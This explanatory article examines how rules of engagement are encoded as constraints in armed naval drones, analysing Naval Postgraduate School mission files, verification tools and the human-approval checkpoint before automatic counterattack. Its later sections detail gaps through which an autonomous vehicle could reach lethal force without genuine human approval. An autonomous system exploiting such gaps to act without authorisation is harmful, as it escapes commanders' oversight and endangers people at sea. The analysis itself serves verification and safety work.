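# Encoding rules of engagement in armed naval drones, and the limits on automatic counterattack

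## Rules of engagement and the use of force at sea

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a military authority that tell its forces when, against whom and how they may use force. Navies wrote them for people, such as captains, watch officers and sailors at a gun, and now need a version for craft with nobody aboard. The US Navy is developing unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), unmanned surface vehicles (USVs, which are boats or ships) and unmanned submarines for both lethal and non-lethal work, according to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*. One way to make such craft follow the ROE is to encode the rules as constraints, which are conditions that must hold before or during an action. If a constraint is breached, the action is blocked or stopped. The hardest case is automatic counterattack, in which a weapon fires in response to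 a detected threat with no human decision between detection and firing.

A slide in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019), from the Naval Postgraduate School, shows a US Navy ship with two distant emergencies, a lifeboat and a pirate attack. The ship can send USVs or UAVs to one or both. The slide lists "locate, track, communicate, beacon" under life-saving force for the lifeboat, and "locate, warn, defend, threaten, attack" under lethal force for the pirates. Both missions need what Brutzman and McGhee call ethical control, because the vehicles will be far away for a long time and only occasionally in contact.

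They leave the five lethal verbs undefined. Naval lawyers have given most of these verbs fairly settled meanings, but those meanings depend on a few legal terms that have to be explained first.

### Orders and law

The law of armed conflict is the international law that governs the conduct of war, including who and what a force may attack. States make it by treaty and custom, and no commander can waive it. A government or coalition issues rules of engagement (ROE), usually for one operation, and they combine law with policy and tactics. ROE may be stricter than the law but never looser. For instance, the law permits some civilian harm in an attack on a military target, but a commander's ROE may forbid any attack where such harm is foreseeable. ROE also apply in peacetime, when most of the law of armed conflict does not.

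Real ROE are generally secret, but the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides an open set of model rules for teaching and exercises. It was written by four military lawyers and officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States. Its format would be familiar to a programmer, since each rule is a numbered sentence with blanks to fill in. One rule forbids a unit to come closer than a stated distance to stated forces. Another requires visual identification of a target plus a stated number of further checks from a list of twelve, which includes thermal imaging, radio intercepts and the contact's track history. If the ROE do not cover an action, a commander must assume no authority beyond self-defence.

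A machine can measure a distance or count how many sensors agree. It has more trouble with the handbook's targeting checklist, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in permission to attack. The second question is whether the target is on a no-strike or restricted list, which a machine can look up. The tenth is whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, which no sensor can measure. Even after the checklist permits an attack, the attacker must keep watching and reassess if circumstances change.

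### Hostile act, hostile intent and the limits on a reply

Outside war, most lawful shooting at sea follows a finding of either a hostile act or hostile intent. The U.S. Navy's *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated. Hostile intent is the imminent threat of such force, so a captain does not have to wait to be attacked before responding.

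Force used against a threat must be necessary and proportionate. It is necessary only if nothing else would effectively counter the threat. It is proportionate if its nature, intensity, scope and duration do not exceed what a decisive response requires.

The law of armed conflict also uses "proportionality" for a separate test, covered by the tenth checklist question. An attack fails this test if it would do civilian harm out of proportion to the concrete military advantage. The related principle of distinction is the duty to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects. At sea, the U.S. Navy applies both tests vessel by vessel, so an officer assesses what a ship is and what it is doing rather than each person aboard.

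Hostile intent is the hardest of these terms to encode. Cole and colleagues require both a capability and an intention, and list typical signs: aimed weapons, an attack profile, closing to within weapon range, and illumination by radar. They warn that no checklist is conclusive. A fishing boat hurrying home across a warship's bow may show two of the four signs. Officers are also supposed to weigh intelligence, politics and local habits, but a drone has only the information about these that someone loaded before launch.

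### The five verbs

Locating a vessel means finding it, identifying it and keeping contact. This needs little permission, since a warship may approach any vessel in international waters to verify its nationality. Most of the limits come from ROE, which may set minimum distances or ban certain sensors. Cole and colleagues distinguish shadowing, which is keeping contact, from marking, which is keeping contact from a position that allows an immediate attack. An armed USV that trails a suspect boat within range of its own gun is marking it, even if its programmers intended only shadowing.

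Warning a vessel means telling its crew that they are heading into danger and what to do about it. The usual means are marine radio, loudspeakers, lights and sirens. ROE seldom restrict warnings, and the handbooks call for one whenever time and circumstances permit. Failure to respond may count as evidence of hostile intent, but the vessel may have a broken radio or a crew that speaks another language.

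The authority a unit needs to use force in defence depends on whom it is defending. Under US doctrine, a commander has the right and the obligation to protect the unit and other US forces nearby. For outsiders, such as a foreign merchant ship, the rules in the Sanremo scheme range from a complete ban to permission to use deadly force to protect a named group, so someone has to choose the rule and name any group it covers before the drone sails. Cole and colleagues keep separate rules for protecting property when no life is at stake, so a navy also has to decide whether a USV under attack with no one aboard counts as a unit defending itself or as property.

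A ship can threaten force by training its guns, switching on the radar that aims them, or firing a warning shot, which is placed near a vessel as a signal and not meant to hurt anyone or break anything. Under the U.S. Navy's interpretation of international law, a warning shot is not a use of force. It still requires permission, because some ROE ban it, and a safe place for the round to land. Aimed weapons and radar illumination are also on the list of signs of hostile intent, so the other crew may reasonably conclude that an attack on them has begun.

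Cole and colleagues define an attack as an act of violence that can reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or damage. This includes disabling fire, which is aimed at a vessel's rudder or engines to stop it without sinking it. Before attacking, a unit needs both permission under its ROE and a legal ground. The ground may be a hostile act or hostile intent that no milder measure will stop, a law-enforcement power, or, in war, the target's status as a lawful military target.

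A crew should try less harmful measures first when there is time, but it does not have to try every one before using force. If a boat is already firing on a merchant ship, the crew may be justified in using force immediately. Software that required every step would be stricter than the law and sometimes too slow.

### One vehicle, three legal settings

Suppose a USV on patrol in peacetime meets a fast boat with armed men aboard, heading for a US warship. The authority to shoot depends on whether the boat has committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent. That authority ends when the boat no longer poses a threat, for instance because it has turned away.

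Piracy is violence, plunder or detention for private ends, committed in international waters by the people on one private ship against another. It is a crime, and pirates are not an enemy force that a navy may attack on sight. For operations against pirates, Cole and colleagues direct drafters of rules of engagement to the rules on protecting others, accomplishing the mission and suppressing piracy. The piracy rules permit deadly force only in situations that the drafter has specified. Some countries allow such force outside war only in self-defence. Chasing pirates into a coastal state's territorial sea requires separate permission and every effort to get that state's consent. The Naval Postgraduate School's pirate mission takes place in this legal setting.

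In an armed conflict, a unit with the right ROE may attack the boat simply because it belongs to a declared hostile force, without waiting for it to do anything. The unit may never attack people who have surrendered or are out of the fight. Only warships may exercise belligerent rights in an international armed conflict, which complicates the use of drones. When experts met to update the main manual on naval warfare, there was considerable opposition to counting certain unmanned craft as warships, according to the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*.

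The boat may look identical on camera in all three cases. The difference is a legal judgement about whether a conflict exists and of what kind, which a government's political leaders generally make. A vehicle cannot work this out from its sensors, so people have to supply it. If the judgement changes while the vehicle is out of contact, the vehicle continues to operate under the old one.

### When the link goes down

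How much this matters depends on the human's role in the decision. Under remote control, a person steers the craft and fires its weapon over a radio link. Under supervised autonomy, the craft operates itself while a person watches and can intervene. A fully autonomous craft completes the task with nobody in a position to intervene. These are simplified definitions, and US policy on autonomous weapons has its own. A single craft can operate in all three modes in an afternoon, since distance, jamming or its parent ship's radio silence can make a supervised craft autonomous without anyone choosing it.

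In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report that the weapons maker Raytheon paid for, a human supervisor can authorise lethal force either in real time or in advance, for stated conditions. If the communications link is lost, the craft must rely on advance authorisation or hold fire. While holding fire, it can still track, warn and store its reports for later, but it cannot stop a boarding.

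Navies already give people permission in advance. Under the Sanremo scheme, a senior commander can hold a rule in reserve and release it case by case, or for a set period, area or mission. Brutzman and colleagues want to write the same controls into a vehicle's orders as preset authorities, safe zones, permission periods and time-outs. Each needs care; with a time-out, for example, the order must specify what the vehicle does if its request for permission goes unanswered, because proceeding after five minutes without an answer is very different from withdrawing.

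An officer who has been given permission to attack in advance can still see that a situation is not what the admiral had in mind, perhaps because the "pirates" are pulling survivors out of the water, but a drone can detect only what its designers equipped it to detect. Advance permission allows the drone to attack anything that fits a description, and when it is out of contact, what counts as fitting depends on its sensors and software.

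### Firing wrongly and failing to fire

Brutzman and colleagues want commanders to be confident that remote vehicles "will do what they are told to do" and will not do anything forbidden. A vehicle can fail by firing on a fishing boat or a friendly ship, or by not firing when it should, leaving a merchant crew to be taken hostage.

Most constraints make a drone less likely to attack a harmless boat but more likely to miss a hostile one. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of every thousand small boats near a shipping lane carry pirates, and that a classifier is right 95% of the time about pirate and innocent boats alike. It will flag nine or ten of the pirate boats and about fifty innocent ones, so roughly five of every six flagged boats are harmless. Requiring a second, independent check of the same quality cuts the number of innocent boats flagged to two or three, but it also doubles the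 share of pirate boats missed, from about one in twenty to one in ten. Two sensors observing the same boat through the same haze are rarely independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

The right balance between acting and holding back depends on the action. A needless warning causes some embarrassment and can be corrected in the next message, but a shell cannot be recalled once it is fired. Still, a navy that treats the defence of its own forces as an obligation cannot assume that holding fire is the safe choice, legally or morally.

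The law makes some allowance for honest mistakes. Under the U.S. Navy's account of the law of armed conflict, a commander is judged on the information available at the time of the decision, not on facts that emerged later. When a USV is out of contact, the commander may have no information more recent than the order.

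## Two rescue missions that show how an order becomes a checkable constraint

If the order is the newest information a commander has, someone needs to check it before the vehicle leaves. The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in Monterey, California, has a method for checking orders, and its two simplest examples involve no weapons. In Sailor Overboard, an aerial drone looks for a person who has fallen off a ship and watches over them until rescuers arrive. In Lifeboat Tracking, a drone stays with a drifting lifeboat beyond the horizon.

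### Phoenix and Aries

The method grew out of two robot submarines. Phoenix, which the school tested at sea in the mid-1990s, was about six feet long and weighed about 600 pounds. According to Brutzman and colleagues, its designers modelled the software on how a crew runs a submarine, and assumed that the top layer, which took the captain's place, needed artificial intelligence. That layer used predicate logic, in which a program derives new facts from known facts and general rules. Phoenix worked well at sea, but the team learned that there is no general way to formally prove that such a program will carry out a given mission correctly. The rules can combine in ways no one anticipated, and there may be no complete list of combinations to check.

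Aries, its larger successor in the early 2000s, did have such a list, because its missions used finite-state logic. The vehicle was always at one step of a fixed set, and when that step ended, the order specified the next one. This logic was enough for every task the team expected to give an autonomous vehicle. Each step could end only in success or failure, so the researchers could trace every possible sequence to its end and confirm that the vehicle would do what they intended.

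This kind of proof covers what the vehicle does after each step, but not whether it judges the step's result correctly. If the drone misidentifies a buoy as the sailor on camera, the search ends in "success" and the drone watches the buoy, still following its order. Brutzman and colleagues accept machine learning to help recognise contacts, but not to follow rules of engagement.

Neither submarine had ethical constraints in its software. The school's researchers began to want them in the early 2010s, as they considered larger and more powerful robots, and *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) proposed checking such constraints during a mission. To success and failure, the team added a third outcome, "exception", for a constraint that the vehicle has broken or is about to break. A drone that searches an area and finds nothing has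 failed and should probably look somewhere else, whereas one that is about to stray out of its permitted area has to stop even though its search hasn't failed. *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2018), published in the *IEEE Journal of Oceanic Engineering*, sets out this three-outcome logic.

Some of the school's early examples label the third branch "violate", which is closer to its original purpose. In the published missions, it also covers breakdowns and other surprises. This keeps the orders short, but a drone with a failing motor takes the same branch as one about to enter a forbidden zone, even though an officer might want them to respond differently.

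### Eight goals for a sailor overboard

Planners start by drawing the mission as a set of goals, with an arrow for each outcome leading to the next goal. They then write the drawing in Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), a format for mission orders that people and machines can both read. AVCL is a form of XML, which labels each piece of information with a tag. Brutzman (2019), in *SailorOverboard.xml*, divides the mission into eight goals. This is the second, with some details left out:

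```xml
<Goal id="Goal2" title="Rendezvous with Sailor" phase="Locate"
      nextOnSuccess="Goal4" nextOnFailure="Goal3" nextOnException="Goal5">
  <Search requiredPD="0.5"/>
  <Duration value="6000"/>
</Goal>
```

The UAV flies straight to the sailor's best known position. If it finds the sailor, it moves to Goal 4 and tracks them. If not, it moves to Goal 3 and searches. If there is an exception, it moves to Goal 5 and heads back. The duration is in seconds, so the drone has 100 minutes. The file does not define `requiredPD`, but it is probably the required probability of detection. If so, the drone may stop looking after a search with only an even chance of finding the sailor, and an officer should know that before approving the order.

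The whole mission fits in a small table:

| Goal | After success | After failure | After exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Launch | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 2. Go to the sailor's best known position | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3. Search for the sailor | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4. Track the sailor until safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5. Return for recovery | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 6. Halt, mission complete | End | End | End |
| 7. Halt and deploy a recovery beacon | End | End | End |
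| 8. Halt and await further orders | End | End | End |

These transitions allow 29 different sequences of outcomes between launch and a final halt, few enough for a patient officer to read them all. Under the fourth row, if the drone loses sight of the sailor while tracking, which presumably counts as failure, it goes home and does not search again. An August 2019 draft by Brutzman and McGhee lists "Lost Sailor Contact" as a possible event. Going home may be acceptable close to the ship, where lookouts are watching and an operator can take manual control, but someone should make that choice deliberately.

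The best argument for the method is that it makes such choices visible. Brutzman and colleagues propose testing whether a tactical officer can read the order and say, "I understand and approve this human-robot mission". If not, they argue, the order is probably ill-defined.

The test works only if the officer reads the same instruction that the machine executes. In Brutzman's file, Goal 3 is titled "Search for Sailor", but its instruction is to mark a target with dye, so a person going by the title will expect a different action from the one the program carries out. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that their vocabulary of twelve goal types is awkward in places. One type, for instance, does not distinguish sending a message from receiving one.

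### Turning rules into conditions

The school's approach is to let the commander plan the mission and then use constraints to limit how the vehicle carries it out. The constraints do not generate the plan. Besides the preset authorities, time-outs and other controls already described, Brutzman and colleagues would write some rules of engagement as success criteria for a goal. This table gives an invented rescue example of each form:

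| Form | Example for a rescue drone | What the vehicle has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Count the sailor as found only when two sensors agree | Whether both sensors show the same person |
| Preset authority | Drop a beacon beside the lifeboat without asking | Whether the object below is the lifeboat |
| Time limit | Search for 100 minutes, then return | How much time has passed |
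| Safe zone | Keep out of the rescue helicopter's approach path | Its own position |
| Permission requirement | Leave the lifeboat only after the ship agrees | Whether a genuine approval has arrived |

A clock is very reliable, and satellite navigation usually is unless someone jams it. The success criterion and the preset authority are less reliable because both depend on recognising an object at sea.

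The published rescue orders leave several of their most important rules as plain-English notes that an officer can understand but a program cannot enforce. The tracking goal in Sailor Overboard includes the note "not to interfere with rescue operations", but the file gives no distance or zone. Lifeboat Tracking mentions a "safe standoff distance" without a number. It also permits a request for guidance "subject to EMCON", the Navy's term for limits on radio and radar emissions, without giving the limits.

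To turn "do not interfere" into a constraint, a planner might require the drone to stay at least 50 metres from the swimmer and any rescue boat. The planner then has to decide what the drone should do if it drifts closer. In the present order, any exception during tracking sends it home. Most officers would probably prefer it to back away and keep watching, which requires another goal. The planner therefore has to add a distance, a way to measure it and a response, because "do not interfere" specifies none of them.

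### Checking the order

A computer first checks an AVCL file against a schema, which lists the permitted tags, their arrangement and the kinds of value each can hold. This catches missing brackets, misspelled instructions and numbers out of range. A build log from the Naval Postgraduate School shows that both rescue files passed this check.

Even so, both files put the drone in the wrong place. A comment beside the launch goal's operating area gives a position in Monterey, at about 122 degrees west. The value in the file is 121.506, with no minus sign, which by the usual convention means east. This puts the operating area in the Yellow Sea, off China's Shandong peninsula. Adding the minus sign would move it to dry land about 35 kilometres east of Monterey. These are demonstration files, and many of their other coordinates are zeros, so nobody would launch a drone with them. But the same mistake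 in a real order would pass the same check, because 121.506 is a valid longitude.

The next step is to convert the order into three-part statements using the Mission Execution Ontology (MEO), a formal vocabulary of missions, goals, constraints, vehicles and the relations between them. For example, a converted file from the Naval Postgraduate School includes the statement "Sailor Overboard starts with Goal 1". Software can then search the statements as it would a database.

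In the vocabulary, one relation links a constraint to the goal it limits, and another links a vehicle to the constraints it can identify. A planner could therefore check whether an order contains any constraint that the assigned drone cannot detect. For example, a drone without a working rangefinder should not receive an order that depends on a 50-metre limit.

The published queries do much less. For each mission, one query lists the goals and their branches, another finds the starting goal, and a third looks for goals that lead back to themselves. The project's website, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, leaves it to future queries to confirm that the necessary ethical constraints are present. Such a query would have little to examine in the two rescue orders, since neither contains an explicit constraint of the kind the ontology describes.

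The last step before use is simulation. By 2020 the team had run a simulated Sailor Overboard with people taking part, in two programming languages. The school also has a simulator, the AUV Workbench, that shows a vehicle's progress on a map. Simulation can reveal mistakes that a schema misses, such as one that puts the drone off Shandong. Brutzman and colleagues reported that the whole method still had to be demonstrated on the full set of missions.

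### The lifeboat and its loops

Lifeboat Tracking is harder because the drone is farther away, stays out longer and repeats some of its work. *LifeboatTracking.xml* (Brutzman, 2019) uses eighteen goals. The drone travels to the search area, finds the lifeboat, reports its position and marks it with a beacon. It then tracks the lifeboat, stays close, sends reports and checks whether another vessel has arrived to relieve the drone. If none has, the drone goes back to tracking.

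Three goals in this cycle have no failure branch, so the vehicle follows the success branch even if they fail. This default comes from the rules that Brutzman and McGhee print beside their diagrams, which require a success branch for every goal except a final one. If a goal has no exception branch, an exception sends the vehicle to a mission-wide exception goal or, if there is none, down the failure branch.

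The defaults guarantee that the vehicle always has a next step, but they can hide a mistake. A drone that fails to track the lifeboat goes on to "Maintain proximity" as though it had succeeded, and two more goals pass before a failure can lead it to request guidance. The planner may have intended this or forgotten a branch. The conversion software gives a warning for each of the five missing branches in the file, then fills them in. A stricter converter would reject the order until a person specified the missing branches.

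The Naval Postgraduate School checks where every branch leads with an exhaustive tester, a Python program that Jon Cefalu demonstrated in December 2020. It starts at launch and tries success, failure and exception at each goal in turn. According to the school's log, the program tested 1,363 paths through Lifeboat Tracking, and 49 of them contain infinite loops. It also found loops in the school's pirate mission, but none in its missions about a decoy on a hospital ship.

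An "infinite loop" here is a path that returns to a goal it has already visited, so the drone could repeat the cycle forever if the outcomes never changed. The 49 cases come from only three places in the order, and the drone's behavior in each is reasonable for a rescue mission. In 24 cases, the drone finds that nobody has relieved it and resumes tracking. In another 24, it asks for guidance, gets it and travels to the search area again. In the remaining case, it cannot find the lifeboat and starts the search over.

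The ontology query for loops should have found these cases too, but it returned an empty table. According to a note in the query, it needs a reasoner (software that derives facts the file only implies), and nobody had configured one yet. A mission without loops would also produce an empty table, so a commander relying on the query would have wrongly concluded that there were none.

Brutzman and McGhee argue that the loops are "not unbounded looping" because human controllers can choose the next task, through new orders or through presets loaded earlier. This is convincing when the controllers can reach the drone, but Lifeboat Tracking is supposed to work with intermittent or lost communications. When the drone is out of contact, only its presets can stop it from looping.

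Brutzman and colleagues list suitable stopping conditions, including a maximum number of repetitions, a deadline, low power, damage and danger to friendly forces. They leave expressing these precisely in AVCL to future work. The diagram includes an exit for low fuel, in which the drone lands on the lifeboat, attaches itself or drifts nearby, and runs a beacon while its power lasts. Brutzman's file contains those goals, but no other goal leads to them. With the file as written, a drone that nobody relieved might circle until its fuel ran out. If its software treated low fuel as an exception, it would try to go home and leave the lifeboat behind. The tester starts from launch and logs only loops, so it doesn't show that part of the order is unreachable. A check for goals that nothing leads to would be easy to add.

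### Well formed, consistent and lawful

An order is well formed if it follows the rules of the format. It is consistent if its parts do not contradict one another and nothing they need is missing. It is lawful if carrying it out would comply with the law of armed conflict and any other applicable law. People can easily assume that an order with one of these properties also has the next, because software produces the same reassuring message whichever one it has checked.

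The method does establish that an order is well formed. This is useful because a garbled order is dangerous, but an order can pass with mistakes in it. Lifeboat Tracking passes even though its first search target is named "Sailor in water", apparently left over from the other mission.

The evidence for consistency is partial. Three-outcome logic lets a program examine every branch, and the exhaustive tester shows that this is practical for missions of this size. Such testing gives an officer good grounds for believing that the order contains no hidden path. The published queries do not check whether the constraints conflict or whether the vehicle can detect them, though the ontology could help answer both questions.

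The group's claims about law go further. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues wrote in 2018 that an ontology could confirm the absence of "logical or legal contradictions". In a 2022 symposium paper, the group described its ontology as supporting "queried proofs of ethical correctness". Such a query can check a legal requirement that someone has expressed as a feature of the order. For example, software could confirm that every path to an attack passes through a goal that requires human approval. It cannot determine whether the person giving approval will judge the target correctly, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, or whether the order conflicts with a rule that nobody encoded.

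So the method does not establish that an order is lawful. Its developers insist that algorithms cannot replace human accountability and that commanders remain answerable for what their vehicles do. But a commander who sees "validated" on a screen needs to know that it may mean only that the file is well formed.

### Trusting the vehicle and the message

To prevent an enemy from replacing an order in transit, Brutzman and colleagues propose a digital signature on each order, so that the vehicle can confirm who sent it and that nobody has altered it. A foolish order can still have a valid signature. They also propose encryption to keep orders private and a tamper-resistant log of every message sent and received. If an enemy captured a drone and used it to attack a neutral ship, the log could help show that the navy never issued the order. It could also expose a gap, such as a missing message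 that withdrew permission to fire.

The vehicle also has to be capable of doing what the order requires. Brutzman and colleagues suggest qualifying vehicles much as the Navy qualifies sailors, through tests on progressively harder missions:

| Level | What the vehicle may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Save lives in close coordination with its commander | Sailor Overboard |
| 2. Intermediate | Save lives at long distance | Lifeboat Tracking |
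| 3. Advanced | Use lifesaving or lethal force over long periods, with restraint throughout | Counter-piracy |
| 4. Operational standard | Do the same where an enemy is trying to deceive it, with human confirmation of what each contact is and authorisation before lethal force | Protecting a naval force |

The group's later work has mostly been about the testing such a scheme would need. In 2021 Brutzman and colleagues proposed collecting data from unmanned vehicles so that researchers could replay and re-evaluate missions. At the fourth level, testers would also have to imitate an opponent who studies the vehicle's rules and tries to exploit them. Testing every branch of an order will not reveal those tricks, because the opponent manipulates what the vehicle perceives.

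## Pirate boats attacking a merchant ship

The Naval Postgraduate School's pirate mission adds a weapon and an opponent. Pirates in small boats try to capture a merchant ship, and a distant US warship sends a drone to catch up with them, warn them off and, if that fails, shoot. Brutzman and colleagues rank the mission one level below their hardest case because nobody jams or deceives the drone.

Brutzman (2019), in *PiratesSeizingMerchantDefense.xml*, set out the drone's orders as 49 goals in AVCL. The file is a research prototype, last modified on 16 February 2020, and still has traces of the rescue missions. The drone is named "RescueDrone", and several goals in the middle of the fight are described as "Track sailor in water". In a runnable version from the Naval Postgraduate School, a person types in the outcome of each goal, and the commands in the school's Python program are orders for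 a human to carry out by hand. The file's faults have therefore put nobody at risk, and anyone can trace them because the file is public.

### From launch to approval

The drone launches (goal 11), flies to the merchant ship's estimated position (12), finds the ship, reports its position and marks it with a beacon (13). It then tracks the ship from "beyond range of small arms" and sends regular reports (14). These goals cover most of "locate", the first of the five verbs. The file gives no figure for small-arms range, so someone would have to supply one before a machine could stay beyond it.

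The drone stops tracking and moves towards a confrontation only when goal 14.9, a check for a "task update", succeeds. It contacts the commander to confirm its authorities (goal 31), then identifies every vessel nearby as friend, foe, neutral or unknown (IFFNU, goal 32). To do so, it passes within range of small arms, takes photographs and records radio and radar signals. It sends its classifications to the ship, and at goal 32.3, the mission's human checkpoint, a human commander must approve them before the drone continues.

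### From warning to attack

Next the drone begins the warning phase and notifies the merchant crew (33). It warns the pirates by loudspeaker, flashing light, siren, smoke and radio, and repeats this for each boat (34). Then it watches the pirates (35). If they retreat, it goes back to tracking the merchant ship. If they attack, it counterattacks. If they do neither, it keeps its distance, reports and checks for new orders (36), which can lead to a warning shot (37).

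In the counterattack (41), the drone engages the boats "in priority order" and shoots "to disable or kill". It then checks whether the pirates are retreating or still attacking. If the drone is short of ammunition (42), it must either hold some in reserve or "fight to the finish", a choice that Brutzman and colleagues call an ethical conundrum. No goal covers accepting a surrender or helping people in the water.

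Goals 34, 37 and 41 correspond to "warn", "threaten" and "attack". No single goal corresponds to "defend", but the drone defends the merchant ship by staying near it (goal 35) and by shooting (goal 41). The drone can attack without first firing a warning shot, which is consistent with the legal rule that a crew need not try every milder measure when there is no time.

This table lists every branch. An asterisk marks a failure branch that is missing from the file, so the default rule sends the drone down the success branch. "Next" means the next step in the sequence.

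| Goal | After success | After failure | After exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11. Launch | 12 | 99 | 99 |
| 12. Go to the area | 13 | 99 | 99 |
| 13. Locate the merchant ship | 13.1 | 21 | 99 |
| 13.1. Report position | 13.2 | 13.2 | 99 |
| 13.2. Mark with beacon | 14 | 21 | 99 |
| 14. Track the merchant ship | 14.1 | 14.1 | 99 |
| 14.1–14.2. Keep distance, report | Next | Next* | 99 |
| 14.3. Continue until further orders | 14.9 | 21 | 99 |
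| 14.9. Task update received? | 30 | 14 | 99 |
| 21. Request guidance | 12 | 99 | 99 |
| 22–22.1. Low fuel, remain with the ship? | Next | Next* | 99 |
| 22.2. Run a beacon | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 30. Begin warning phase | 31 | 31* | 99 |
| 31. Confirm mission authorities | 32 | 32* | 99 |
| 32. Identify vessels | 32.1 | 32.1 | 99 |
| 32.1–32.2. Photograph, classify | Next | Next* | 99 |
| 32.3. Human confirms classifications | 33 | 14 | 99 |
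| 33. Commence warnings | 33.1 | 14 | 99 |
| 33.1. Notify the merchant crew | 34 | 14 | 99 |
| 34. Send warnings | 34.1 | 34.1 | 99 |
| 34.1–34.3. Use several channels, keep distance, report | Next | Next* | 99 |
| 34.4. Repeat for every boat | 35 | 14 | 99 |
| 35. Observe the response | 35.1 | 35.1 | 99 |
| 35.1. Pirates retreat? | 14 | 35.2 | 99 |
| 35.2. Pirates attack? | 40 | 35.3 | 99 |
| 35.3–35.5. Keep distance, report, continue | Next | Next* | 99 |
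| 36. Task update received? | 37 | 35 | 14 |
| 37. Fire warning shot | 31 | 31 | 99 |
| 40. Begin counterattack | 41 | 41 | 99 |
| 41. Attack the pirate boats | 41.1 | 41.1* | 99 |
| 41.1. Pirates retreat? | 14 | 41.2 | 99 |
| 41.2. Pirates attacking? | 41.3 | 41.3* | 42 |
| 41.3–41.5. Keep distance, report, continue | Next (36 after 41.5) | Next* | 99 |
| 42. Low ammunition: disengage? | 14 | 41.3 | 90 |
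| 43. Check for guidance during the attack | 14 | 41 | 90 |
| 90. Relieved by another vessel or aircraft? | 14 | 14 | 99 |
| 99. Return for recovery | 99.1 (end) | 99.2 (end) | 99.3 (end) |

### Removing one branch

To check whether the drone can ever fire without the human approval at goal 32.3, we can treat the file as a graph, with goals as points and outcomes as arrows between them. We then delete the success arrow from 32.3 to the warnings (33) and follow every remaining arrow from launch.

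The drone can reach 45 of the 49 goals with the arrow in place and 21 without it. Without the arrow, it can still travel, find and track the merchant ship, ask for guidance, classify the boats and go home. The 24 goals it loses include the warning shot and the attack, so every route to either one passes through success at the human checkpoint, even if the drone repeats loops along the way.

The same method shows which other steps stand between the drone and its first attack:

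| Step | Does the drone have to reach it before attacking? | Does it have to succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a task update (14.9) | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm mission authorities (31) | Yes | No |
| Photograph and classify the boats (32.1, 32.2) | Yes | No |
| Human confirms classifications (32.3) | Yes | Yes |
| Warn the pirates (34, 34.1) | Yes | No |
| Find that the pirates are attacking (35.2) | Yes | Yes |
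| Fire a warning shot (37) | No | No |

A drone with a broken loudspeaker and radio could therefore attack pirates who never heard a warning. It could also ask the commander to confirm classifications even if it had failed to take any photographs, and only the commander's refusal would stop it.

The human checkpoint is a strong safeguard, but it covers warnings as well as weapons, so a drone that cannot reach its commander may not even sound a siren. The checkpoint also has no time limit for an answer. The file does not specify whether the drone's software treats a lost link as a failure, which would return the drone to tracking the merchant ship, or as an exception, which would make it fly home.

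### Two thousand paths

The Naval Postgraduate School's exhaustive tester, which follows paths one at a time, did not finish the pirate mission. It stopped after 2,000 paths because a build setting capped each mission at 2,000 runs. According to the school's log, 385 of those paths contained infinite loops. The log ends with "BUILD SUCCESSFUL", even though this was the only one of six missions that the tester did not cover exhaustively.

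Those 2,000 paths are a poor sample. The tester tries success first at each goal and changes later outcomes before earlier ones, so when it stopped, every path it had tried began with the same 24 successes. It had not tried a refusal at the human checkpoint, a failure to confirm authorities, or a case in which the pirates neither retreated nor attacked.

The whole file has about 38 million paths, counted the tester's way. The log shows roughly 3,800 paths covered across all six missions in three seconds. At that speed the pirate mission would take about eight hours, which is feasible overnight, so the cap was a choice of convenience. Finding out whether the drone can attack without approval doesn't require following every path, however. The graph has only 138 arrows, and a program can delete one and follow the rest in well under a second.

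*Reasoning and querying examples using Protégé tool with transformed AVCL missions* (Blais and Brutzman, 2020) reports that a different tool, a reasoner, found two mistakes in an earlier version of the pirate mission. Two goals, "Pirates attack?" (35.2) and the check for relief (90), each had a branch leading back to itself, which the ontology forbids. The team has since corrected both goals, and Blais and Brutzman note that their other checks had missed the problem. The reasoner could find these branches because the ontology has a rule against them, but no rule requires a refusal branch at a goal that confirms authority, so a file without one passes.

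At the tester's demonstration in December 2020, Cefalu also connected the pirate mission to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. The Naval Postgraduate School describes some of the game's responses as "outlandish". But real pirates may also act in ways the diagram doesn't anticipate, and a test that supplies only success, failure and exception cannot show how an odd event would be classified as one of the three.

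### What success at the checkpoint means

The proof about goal 32.3 depends on what the drone's software counts as success there. The goal has the same instruction, `MonitorTransmissions`, and the same note, "Contact operational commander", as goal 32.2, which sends the contact reports. Goal 32.3 is a checkpoint only because its human-readable description requires approval from a human commander. A programmer who worked from the instruction alone might record success as soon as the message was sent. The drone would then pass the checkpoint without approval, and the graph would look the same.

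It is also unclear what the commander is approving. In the file, the commander approves the classifications, but in the diagram by Brutzman and McGhee, the same goal is "Required to authorize use of Lethal Force". Brutzman and colleagues treat these as separate decisions, in which the human must both confirm what each contact is and order lethal force before it is used. An officer may be sure that the boats belong to pirates and still not want anyone to shoot, particularly because the law outside war does not allow a navy to attack pirates on sight. A single checkpoint does not let the officer confirm the classifications while withholding permission to use lethal force.

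A better file would have separate goals for confirming that the boats are pirates and for getting permission to use force if they attack. Each goal would succeed only when the drone received a signed message giving that specific approval. The drone could warn the boats before or after the first approval, but warning them would not give it permission to fire.

### An approval from hours ago

The pirates' attack is the legal ground for shooting, and the drone decides on its own whether an attack has begun. If goal 35.2, "Pirates attack?", succeeds, the next goal starts the counterattack and the one after that opens fire. The counterattack is therefore automatic, authorised in advance by the earlier approval.

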